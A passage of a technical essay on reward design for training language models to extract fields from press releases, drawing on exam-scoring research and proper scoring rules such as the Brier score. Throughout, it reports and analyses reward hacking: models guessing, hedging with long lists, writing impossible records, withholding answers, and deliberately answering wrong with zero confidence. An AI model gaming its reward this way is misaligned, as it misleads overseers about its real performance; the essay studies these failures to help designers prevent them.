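| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Babcock and colleagues, who work for a publisher of nursing exam materials, advise candidates who know little to exploit this by ticking an odd number of options, such as three out of five or six. As the table shows, an even number of ticks can split equally between right and wrong, which earns nothing, while an odd number always leaves more on one side.

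They also advise candidates who are sure of two or more right answers to stop there. Someone who knows two of the three and picks a third from the remaining four options has a 25% chance of gaining a point and a 75% chance of losing one, for an average of −0.5. Such a candidate has points to lose, so the floor gives no protection. It protects only the candidates who know least. (The advice depends partly on guesswork about how many options are usually right, which the council keeps secret.)

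Dickison lists a reduction in guessing and "gaming the items" among the benefits of partial credit. Whether this is true depends on which scoring rule it is compared with. Three random ticks earn 20% of the marks under the nursing rule and would earn 50% if wrong ticks lost no marks, but they would have earned only 5% under the old all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit therefore increased the marks available from guessing, and the penalty for wrong ticks only partly offsets that increase.

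The effect of a reward floor depends on where the designer applies it. Suppose a model is 40% sure of each of five independent fields and the penalty for a wrong value is 1. Filling in all five earns an average of −1.0 without a floor, +0.51 with a floor on the record's total and +2.0 with a floor on each field. A blank record earns 0 in all three cases, so with either floor, guessing earns more on average than leaving the record blank.

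Examiners have good reasons to avoid negative marks. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (2023), a review of marking rules, notes that the law in some countries, including Germany, may not allow them, and recommends 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. None of the German dental schools surveyed in *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* (2024) used them. Pink and colleagues add that penalties may partly measure a candidate's willingness to take risks. These objections matter little for a training reward, because no one needs to protect a model from unfair marks, and training is supposed to influence how willing it is to guess.

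Removing the floor also requires scoring unreadable outputs below the worst possible readable record. If an unreadable output still earned 0, it would score higher than a readable record with more wrong fields than right ones, and a model could learn to break the format.

### The same answers under different rules

In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of scoring rule matters by applying 41 published rules to answers that dental students had already given. For 828 answers to questions in which students marked each of five or six statements as true or false, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.96, depending on the rule. For questions that asked students to pick a stated number of options, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.98.

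On the true/false questions, students averaged 0.51 under all-or-nothing marking and 0.86 with credit for each correctly marked statement. Tossing a coin for every statement would average 0.50 under the second rule. Subtracting the same amount for each wrong statement lowered the students' average to 0.72. Because the software did not let students skip statements, this penalty only rescales the per-statement score so that coin-tossing averages 0 (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72). The researchers applied the rules after the students had finished their exams, so the study can't show whether a rule changes how people guess.

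Scoring the same outputs with and without a penalty for wrong answers can reveal over-reporting. *INPRESS* (2026), a survey of 303 respondents' knowledge of invasive pressure monitoring, scored questions with several right options both ways. One question averaged 0.82 without the penalty and 0.16 with it, because many respondents had also ticked wrong options. On three others, the penalty lowered the average by 0.11 or less. A designer can run the same comparison on logged outputs, and a large gap would show which fields the model over-reports.

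Some rules give credit for narrowing the choice. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* describes one that gives a candidate a point for every wrong option ruled out, but nothing if the right answer is ruled out too. A candidate who rules out two of five options at random keeps the right answer with probability 3/5 and then earns 2 points, for an average of 1.2 out of a possible 4. A reward that gave similar credit for a shortlist of provinces would be just as exposed to guessing. A model could strike out 17 of the 34 provinces without reading the release and average 8.5 points out of 33, about a quarter of full marks.

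### When a model stops answering

All these rules make a blank at least as good as a wrong value. Xu and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, too many blanks, with the search agent that withheld answers after training on word F1. Its overall score dropped sharply because it was answering a smaller share of questions, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed fairly steady.

Their explanation is that a missing answer earned 0, the same as a wrong one, so the agent could skip the work of reasoning at no cost. They added two small penalties:

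$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, for models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| F1 with both penalties | 0.429 | 0.321 |

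The penalties stopped the collapse and raised the larger model's score by 0.038. It beat exact match by a small margin, 0.007, and did better on five of the seven sets. The two penalties were used together, so the results don't show how much the penalty for missing answers contributed.

Scoring blanks and errors equally can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives both 0. With no penalty for errors, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than a blank, so the agent was moving away from the highest reward. More likely, answers and blanks earned about the same on questions the agent nearly always got wrong, and nothing pushed it back once it had drifted towards blanks. F1 may make this drift more likely, but Xu and colleagues also show an agent trained on exact match, with a prompt that required written reasoning, refusing late in training to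 answer questions it was capable of answering.

### Two kinds of blank

The penalty for giving no answer makes a blank score lower than a wrong answer, so the agent should always guess. This makes sense when every question has an answer. But some press releases don't name the group that an operation targeted, and a model trained with the same reward would learn to invent one.

The scoring program can tell these cases apart because it has the reference answer. A blank should cost something when the reference contains a value, and earn credit when it doesn't:

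| Output | The release states a value | The release states none |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | 1 | (impossible) |
| Blank | −*b* | 1 |
| Wrong or invented value | −*c* | −*c* |

The model doesn't see the reference, so it has to weigh two uncertainties. Let *q* be the chance that the release states a value at all, and *p* the chance that the model's best candidate is the right one. Reporting the candidate earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and a blank earns (1 − *q*) − *bq*. The candidate is the better choice when

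$$p > 1 - q\,\frac{1 + b}{1 + c}$$

Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. If the release is certain to name a group, the model should report its best candidate when it is more than 25% sure of it. If there is an 80% chance that the release names a group, the model needs to be more than 40% sure. If that chance is below 57%, it should leave the field blank whatever the candidate, because *p* can't be larger than *q*. If *b* equals *c*, a blank is scored like any other value, and the model should choose the blank or its best candidate, whichever is more likely to be correct.

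The penalty *b* for a blank should usually be smaller than the penalty *c* for a wrong value, since a user can see that a field is blank and look it up, while a wrong value passes unnoticed. It should still be above zero, or a model that often fails gains little reward by continuing to attempt answers. A model that could report its confidence would give the user more information than a value or a blank alone, and proper scoring rules reward honest reports.

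Giving credit for correct blanks brings back the problem of the constant record. With these scores, a model that always leaves the target group blank averages −0.05 if 30% of the releases name no group, but +0.55 if 70% name none. In the second case, the designer can lower the credit for a correct blank or rebalance the training data.

The program also has to detect blanks reliably. The reward should treat an explicit "not stated" as an answer and a missing field as a possible formatting error. Lists need a special case because F1 is 0/0 when both the reference and the output are empty. If the program returns 0 there, a correct empty list earns no more credit than a list of invented items. Some blanks in the reference are annotators' oversights, so a designer should read a sample of the "invented" values before penalising them.

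### Grades of nearly right

So far, every value has been right or wrong. A date with the correct month and the wrong day is arguably somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious how much credit it deserves, if any. Exam designers have no standard practice for scoring partly correct answers either, according to *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items* (2026), which proposes a method that combines data with expert judgement about which combinations of answers should be eligible for credit. *Chapter 12 Partial Credit Models*, from an online textbook, reports that test writers often base an item's maximum mark on how hard it is or how long it takes.

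Statistical models of exam answers can test whether an intermediate grade measures anything. The simplest, the Rasch model, places a candidate's ability θ and a question's difficulty δ on one scale and gives the probability of a right answer as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

As Williams and Betts illustrate, a candidate whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 1.1 higher has a 75% chance.

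Geoff Masters extended this in 1982 to questions with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *m*. Under his partial credit model, which Williams and Betts describe for the REx-PN, the probability of reaching exactly level *x* is

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\exp \sum_{j=1}^{x} (\theta - \delta_j)}{\sum_{h=0}^{m} \exp \sum_{j=1}^{h} (\theta - \delta_j)}$$

The sum is 0 when *x* or *h* is 0. Each step δⱼ is the ability at which levels *j* − 1 and *j* are equally likely. Among candidates at one of those two levels, the chance of being at the higher one follows the Rasch formula with δⱼ as the difficulty.

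Masters' model has two common alternatives. Eiji Muraki's generalised partial credit model (1992) multiplies every θ − δⱼ by a slope that differs between questions, so some questions can separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others. Each question's marks then count in proportion to its slope, whereas Masters' model needs only the unweighted total to estimate ability. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model (1969) describes the chance of reaching level *x* or higher, with a separate threshold for each level. These thresholds have to rise from level to level, because reaching level 2 or higher can't be more likely than reaching level 1 or higher. Masters' steps have no such restriction and may come out in the wrong order.

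The next table gives two versions of a field with three levels, such as a wrong date, the right month and the exact date. The steps are −1 then 1 in one version and 1 then −1 in the other.

| Ability | Steps −1, 1: wrong / month / exact | Steps 1, −1: wrong / month / exact |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.72 / 0.27 / 0.01 | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.79 / 0.11 / 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.21 / 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.16 / 0.42 |
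| 1 | 0.06 / 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.01 / 0.27 / 0.72 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.94 |

When the steps are in order, the middle level is the most likely result for abilities between −1 and 1. It is never the most likely result when the steps are reversed, because it is then more likely than the bottom level only at abilities above 1, and more likely than the top level only at abilities below −1.

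### Are reversed steps a fault?

David Andrich, who developed a closely related model, argues that reversed steps mean the marking has failed. A mark of 2 is supposed to mean that the candidate has passed both steps, which makes sense only if the second step is further up the scale than the first. He gives the example of the grades fail, pass, credit and distinction, where reversed steps could mean that a student on the border between pass and credit has a higher ability than one on the border between credit and distinction, which nobody designing a grading system intends.

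The opposing view is that a step compares only two neighbouring levels. Reversed steps would then mean that few candidates stop at the middle level, and would not show whether the levels are in the wrong order. The arithmetic supports this view, since the average mark in the reversed example still rises with ability, from 0.32 at ability −1 to 1.00 at 0 and 1.68 at 1. Under Masters' formula, the average mark rises with ability whatever the steps are, and candidates at a higher level are on average more able.

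The second view seems closer to what matters for a reward. Credit for the right month does harm if the outputs that earn it are no better than the wrong ones, and the order of the steps can't be used to check that. If the steps are reversed, though, the middle level may not be worth the trouble. When the steps are in order, a model with an ability of −1 gets the exact date in 6% of outputs and the month alone in 47%, so partial credit gives it far more to learn from. When they are reversed, both figures are 11%, so the middle level adds much less, and the designer still has to defend it against gaming.

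### Fitting the model to logged outputs

An exam has thousands of candidates, but a training run has only one model. To get a range of abilities, a designer can use several models as candidates, such as the untrained model, checkpoints saved during a trial run and a few larger or smaller models.

1. Run every version several times on the same few hundred inputs, and record the level that each field reaches.
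2. Estimate each version's ability from the other fields, or preferably from a sample of records that people have graded.
3. Estimate the steps. For a version with ability θ, step *x* is roughly θ − ln(*n*ₓ / *n*ₓ₋₁), where *n*ₓ is the number of outputs at level *x*. Standard software combines the estimates from all versions.
4. Check that better attempts really do reach higher levels, and merge any level that fails with the one below it.

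For example, if a version with ability 0 gives 21 wrong dates, 58 with the right month and 21 exact ones, the steps are about −1.02 and 1.02, similar to those of the ordered field in the table.

The last check matters most, and it doesn't need the full model. Take each output's average score on the other four fields, and compare the averages for outputs at each level of the date field. (All the outputs should be for the same releases, or else the designer should first subtract each release's average, because an easy release raises every field at once.) The results might look like this, with invented figures:

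| Date field | Average score on the other fields |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.45 |
| Right year only | 0.44 |
| Right month | 0.58 |
| Exact date | 0.71 |

Outputs with only the right year are no better than those with a wrong date, perhaps because most releases come from the same two or three years and the model can guess. Credit for the year would reward guessing, so the designer should merge the year-only level with the bottom level. Credit for the month seems justified. The share of tests passed, a popular grade for code, often fails this kind of check.

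The models assume that fields are independent once ability is taken into account, but fields from one release may not be. The nursing exam has a similar problem because six questions share one patient. Muntean and Betts measured how strongly the answers to such questions still correlated after allowing for ability, in 111 case studies taken by 90,000 candidates. The median correlation was 0.11 and every case study was below 0.3, which they consider low enough. The correlation might be higher between fields in a record. For example, an event type of "detention" almost implies that the number captured is above zero, so a model that gets one right will usually get the other right too, and the reward largely counts the same information twice.

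A fit can also go out of date as the model trains. Pink and colleagues stress that their results hold only if the marking rule doesn't change candidates' behaviour, but a reward is meant to change behaviour. For example, once the right month earns credit, a model may learn to copy it from the publication date at the top of the release. The designer should therefore repeat the last check on outputs from the trained model. If more outputs reach the middle level but their other fields are no better than those of outputs with a wrong date, the middle level no longer tracks ability and should earn no credit.

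## Rewarding the honest answer when the model is unsure

The user can learn from a value or a blank only whether the model's chance of being right was above the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) that the penalty sets. An answer such as "Helmand, 70%" is more informative if the model is right about 70% of the time when it writes 70%. Statisticians have studied scores that reward honest probabilities since Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts in 1950. Their theory is also useful for rewards that don't score probabilities, because it shows which answer earns the most on average when the model is unsure. Under several common rewards, that answer is a list of guesses or a record that can't be true.

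### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability distribution *P*, the outcome *x* occurs, and the forecaster earns *S*(*P*, *x*). Write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the average score when outcomes follow *Q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \ge S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

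and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same. A forecaster who thinks that *Q* is the truth can't gain by reporting anything else. (Most recent papers flip the sign and minimise the score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.)

In the simplest case, the model gives a single answer and states its confidence *q* in it. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

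- The Brier score is −(*q* − *z*)².
- The logarithmic score is log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average Brier score is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. Misstating the confidence by 0.2 therefore costs 0.04 on average. (A given answer is either right or wrong, so *p* here means the share of right answers among inputs that the model can't tell apart.)

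Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests the penalty −|*q* − *z*|, which resembles the Brier score without the square. Under this penalty, a model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.42 if it states 70% and −0.30 if it states 100%. The average is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is always 0% or 100%.

Rewarding a model with the probability it gave to the right answer has the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery show how large the effect can be, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a factor and looked for the factor that gave the best result under each score. For four proper scores,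 the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41. For a score equal to the probability density at the observed pressure, it was 0.05, which would have made already overconfident forecasts twenty times narrower.

### Two guesses in one field

Most extraction rewards score an answer that has no probability attached. A designer can still work out which answer has the highest average reward, given the model's uncertainty.

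Take a field with one correct value, scored by F1 over the values that the model reports. If the model names *k* candidates and one is right, precision is 1/*k* and recall is 1, so F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). Let *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ … be the chances of the candidates, in order. Naming only the likeliest earns *p*₁ on average, and naming the top two earns 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/3. The pair is better when

$$\frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{3} > p_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_2 > \frac{p_1}{2}$$

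So a model should hedge whenever its second choice is more than half as likely as its first. The same algebra shows that a model already naming *k* candidates gains from adding the next one if its probability exceeds (*p*₁ + … + *pₖ*)/(*k* + 1). Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) give this as a general stopping rule in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, crediting earlier work on classifiers that may return several classes.

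Under the Jaccard score, *k* candidates that include the right one earn 1/*k*. The average reward is then (*p*₁ + … + *pₖ*)/*k*, the mean of the candidates' chances, and a mean can't be larger than its largest member. Hedging never pays, although it costs nothing when the candidates are equally likely. For example, suppose that a model gives Helmand a 50% chance, Kandahar 30% and Uruzgan 20%:

| Answer | Average F1 | Average Jaccard |
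|---|---|---|
| Helmand | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Helmand, Kandahar | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Helmand, Kandahar, Uruzgan | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The two scores rank individual answers in the same order, but their results differ here because averages also depend on the spacing between scores. If a model could only guess the province at random, its best strategy under F1 would be to list all 34, which scores 2/35, compared with an average of 1/34 for a single guess.

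Under any scoring rule, if a list of *k* candidates that includes the right one earns at most 1/*k* of full credit, hedging never raises the expected reward. With more credit than that, hedging does better than a single guess whenever the candidates are equally likely. Dividing the credit by the number of reported values gives exactly 1/*k*. For a field that can hold only one value, rejecting any output with two is simpler still.

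### A record that can't be true

Suppose a record has a province and a district, and the model has narrowed the answer to three possibilities: Marja in Helmand (30%), Sangin in Helmand (30%) and Panjwayi in Kandahar (40%). The table shows the average reward for each of these records and one other.

| Record | All-or-nothing | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Helmand, Marja | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Helmand, Sangin | 0.30 | 0.45 |
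| Kandahar, Panjwayi | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Helmand, Panjwayi | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to Helmand as the province and 0.4 to Panjwayi, the likeliest district. Panjwayi isn't in Helmand, so a record containing both must be wrong. But if the reward averages the two fields, that record has an expected reward of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.50, more than any record that might be right. The model therefore does best by writing it, even if it has learned that Panjwayi is in a different province.

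As Waegeman and colleagues explain, rewarding the share of correct parts encourages the model to give the most likely value for each part separately, while an all-or-nothing reward encourages it to give the most likely complete record. These answers differ only when the fields depend on each other and the model is too unsure for one record to be clearly the most likely, as is the case for much of early training.

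Which reward is better depends on how the record will be used. Someone who only counts operations by province would prefer "Helmand", which is right 60% of the time, to the Kandahar record, which is right 40% of the time. Someone who sends a team to the district needs the two fields to agree. A gate that rejects any district outside the stated province removes the impossible record and leaves the two Helmand records tied for first. Another option is to base a share *w* of the reward on whether the whole record is right and the rest on the fraction of fields that are right. The impossible record then stops being the best answer once *w* exceeds 1/7, and the Kandahar record becomes the best once *w* exceeds 1/3. These figures hold only for this example, but they suggest that a fairly modest bonus for fully correct records can help.

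### Which items belong in a list

A score is easiest to analyse when it adds up a separate penalty for each item. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) studies a loss with a penalty of α for each surplus item and 1 − α for each missed one. Like the penalty for a wrong value, these penalties set a fixed threshold. The best list contains every item whose chance of being correct is above α, regardless of how well the model does on the rest of the task.

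The items don't have to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The designer can also give some items more weight than others without moving the threshold, as long as each item's weight applies equally to missing it and to reporting it wrongly. The result also holds for predicting regions, with area in place of the number of items. Fissler and colleagues give floods and tumours as examples.

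Under F1, the threshold for including an item depends on the list's score. F1 is 2 × (right items)/(reported items + correct items). Adding an item with probability *s* of being right raises the numerator by 2*s* on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises on average only if *s* is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the exact version for F1 computed over a large batch, where the best threshold is half the best F1 the model can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%.

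Under F1, whether to report an item depends on the probabilities of all the others. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being correct is worth reporting if it is the most probable in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold for reporting is about 1/3, so the model should leave the same item out.

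A model that can't distinguish the items at all scores best on average by reporting all of them. For the release that names twelve districts, three of them correct, reporting one district at random earns an average F1 of 0.13, reporting three at random averages 0.25, and reporting all twelve earns 0.40. Lipton and colleagues point out that this can work badly in practice, as with the 26,853 subject headings used to index medical articles. When F1 is computed separately for each heading and then averaged, a system that loses the information that predicts a rare heading does best by attaching that heading to articles frequently.

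Jaccard scoring resists hedging only when there is one correct value. If three of twelve districts are correct, listing all twelve earns 0.25, while guessing three at random earns 0.16 on average.

A training reward usually computes F1 on a single short list, and knowing each item's probability of being correct is not enough to choose the best list to report. Waegeman and colleagues give two cases in which four items have individual probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. In the first, exactly one item is correct, and the best report is the most likely item. In the second, half of the references are empty and the rest contain the first item plus one of the others. The best report is then an empty list, assuming that a correct empty list earns 1. They also construct a case in which the best report omits the most likely item, because that item is correct only as part of a long list and would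 earn little alone.

Optimising one score can therefore lead to a much lower result on the score the user cares about. Waegeman and colleagues prove that including each item that is more likely than not to belong, which maximises the expected share of correct yes-or-no decisions, can lower expected F1 by up to 0.5. Choosing the most likely complete list can lower it by up to 0.62 with four possible items and 0.87 with ten. These are worst cases, and the losses in the paper's ordinary examples are small. But a designer who wants a list of everything that is at least 30% likely can avoid these losses by using an additive score with α = 0.3, which rewards exactly that list.

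### Ranges for numbers

When a release reports "several" deaths, a range may be more honest than a single number. But if the reward is 1 when the range contains the reference and 0 otherwise, the model can write "between 0 and a million" every time and get the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the range's width.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value *x* with probability 1 − α, it is

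$$S(l, u; x) = -(u - l) - \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - x,\, 0) - \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x - u,\, 0)$$

The model loses one point per unit of width in its range, and loses more if the true value falls outside, in proportion to the distance. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and each unit outside the range subtracts 20 points. If the true number killed is 12, the range 2–9 scores −7 − 20 × 3 = −67, 0–100 scores −100, and 2–12 scores −10.

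A model scores best on average by reporting its honest range. Raising the upper end by one small unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 2/α from it if the value lies above the range. These effects balance when the chance of the value lying above the range is α/2. The same holds at the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves out 5% on each side.

It is tempting to use something simpler, such as a fixed bonus for containing the value minus a fixed charge per unit of width. That reward makes the model include only those values that are probable enough to pay for their width. If the model is very unsure, no value is, and the best range shrinks to a point. Gneiting and Raftery tested this kind of range in a simulation of a series whose variability changes over time, alongside two others:

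| How the 95% range was set | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the current variability | 95.01% | 4.00 | −9.55 |
| Same range at all times | 95.08% | 5.45 | −16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for its coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | −10.64 |

The last method has the right average coverage and the smallest average width, so it would win any comparison based on those two averages, but it ranks second on the interval score. It achieves those averages by giving a single point when the series is most variable, which is when a user most needs a range.

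A designer can't avoid this by asking for the shortest range with 90% coverage. Fissler and colleagues prove that, over broad classes of distributions, no scoring rule makes that range the best one to report. The designer has to ask for the 5% and 95% points instead.

The interval score has no lower limit, so one very bad range could outweigh the rest of a record's reward. Capping the loss would bring back the problem of the floor on exam marks. A safer option is for the program to put *l*, *u* and *x* through the same increasing function before scoring them. Gneiting and Raftery also showed that the score stays proper under this change. With *x*/(*x* + 10), for instance, every count becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the loss can't exceed 20 for a 90% range.

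### Distributions over trees and graphs

A model unsure about a whole tree or graph could report several candidates with a probability for each. The Brier score would work, but it treats a candidate with one wrong edge as no better than one with every edge wrong. Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of scores that take distance into account:

$$S(P, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X, X') - \mathbb{E}\,d(X, x)$$

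Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the reported distribution, *x* is the reference, and *d* measures how different two structures are. The first term adds half the average distance between the model's candidates to the reward. The second subtracts the average distance between the candidates and the reference.

Without that refund, the model would score best by hiding its uncertainty. Suppose two trees are a distance of 1 apart and the model gives them 60% and 40% chances of being correct. Without the refund, reporting those chances gives an average reward of −0.48, while reporting only the likelier tree gives −0.40. With the refund, the honest report averages −0.24 and the single tree still averages −0.40.

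Not every distance works. It has to be a negative definite kernel, which means that for any structures *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and any weights *a*₁, …, *aₙ* that add up to zero,

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i a_j\, d(x_i, x_j) \le 0$$

If the condition fails, some dishonest report beats an honest one. Natural measures, such as the number of edits that turn one tree into another, may not meet it. A safe approach is to list every possible edge, write each graph as a row of ones and zeros, and use the straight-line distance between the rows. This distance is the square root of the number of edges that differ. Scoring with it is a case of the energy score, which uses the straight-line distance raised to a power between 0 and 2 and is strictly proper.

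Without the square root, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a dishonest report can score as well as the honest one. Suppose the true graph is equally likely to contain edges 1 and 2 or edges 3 and 4. A dishonest report gives equal chances to two impossible graphs, one with edges 1 and 3 and the other with edges 2 and 4. It still gives each edge a probability of 50%, as the honest report does. If *d* is the plain number of differing edges, both reports score −1, because counting edges one at a time, like counting correct fields, ignores which ones occur together. With the square root, the honest report scores −0.50 and the dishonest one −0.91.

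### Training with a scored confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance.

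The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded only on the Brier score can write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and score perfectly. Under honest reporting, the Brier score averages −*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right, so it is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses per question, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares several rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

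| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score only, training just the discussion and confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 |
| 1 if right, 0.5 for declining, 0 if wrong | 62.1% | 0.31 |

The model with the fourth reward started from one that had already learned the task, and it unlearned it completely, giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The last reward is a priced blank of the kind examiners use. It taught the model when to decline but not how sure it was. (Damani and colleagues measured its confidence by telling it never to decline.)

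The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 slightly overstates the improvement. A model with 62.1% accuracy that wrote "62%" after every answer would have a calibration error near zero, but the user couldn't use that number to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from ending general overconfidence, and a smaller part came from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. That smaller part is real, since the RLCR model used the whole range of confidence and its more confident answers were right more often.

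On six other sets of questions, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but much lower than the 0.46 for correctness training and 0.40 for the untrained model. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR cut the error on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Prompting the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The gain also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

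### When being wrong on purpose pays

The logarithmic score is proper, but adding it to correctness can reward deliberate errors. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly with 50% confidence, averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which models could choose among five options, with too little evidence to choose well, or give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and was never right, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version lost some accuracy but did not collapse, so a model won't necessarily exploit the loophole.

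Damani and colleagues also prove a general condition, which amounts to requiring that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The Brier version meets this condition. At a confidence of 0, for example, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0.

The wrong weights can reward a model for deliberate errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a version that gives correctness a weight of α and calibration a weight of 1 − α, and shows that honest confidence is best for any α below 1. But if α is 0.3, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0.3 and a wrong one earns 0.7, so a model with less than a 57% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering wrong on purpose and reporting zero confidence. To prevent this, correctness needs at least half of the weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions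 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls such deliberate errors "confidence reward hacking" and reports that they can arise on practical datasets.

Other work changes what the model reports or how it trains. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues against reinforcement learning where the correct label is known and the options form a fixed list. The designer can then train directly on the scoring rule, which has the same optimum without sampling noise. This applies to a province field but not to a free-form name, which has no fixed list of options.

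For a record, the natural extension is one confidence per field. This would show the user which fields to check, but it doesn't fix the faults of the share-of-fields reward. With honest confidence, each field's expected reward is the square of its chance of being right. "Helmand, Panjwayi" then averages (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26, still more than 0.23 for Helmand with Marja and 0.16 for the Kandahar record. A single confidence for the whole record, scored all-or-nothing, would lead the model to give the Kandahar record with 40% confidence.

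The constant record from earlier still earns reward. Under the same invented rates that gave it 0.54, it now averages 0.34 if the model states those rates as its confidence. A model that reads each field correctly half the time, and can't tell which fields it got right, averages 0.25. If it can tell, it averages 0.50. Scoring confidence therefore favours reading over blind guessing only when the model has some idea which fields it has read correctly.

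### What properness leaves out

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that the scoring program will accept its answer, which is not always the probability that the answer is true. If the reference has "paktya" and the program has no alias table, the honest confidence in the alternate spelling "paktia" is close to zero. If a tenth of the references are wrong in ways the model can't predict, a model that reads perfectly should state about 90% confidence. And if a lenient judge accepts a meaningless answer, the model scores best by stating full confidence in it.

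Properness also guarantees only that the honest report scores best on average, not that training will reach it. Near the optimum, the Brier score gives little incentive to improve. If the true probability is 70%, stating 75% lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025, while the correctness term can change by a whole point from one answer to the next. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration. Designers should therefore measure calibration on held-out data, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also advises.

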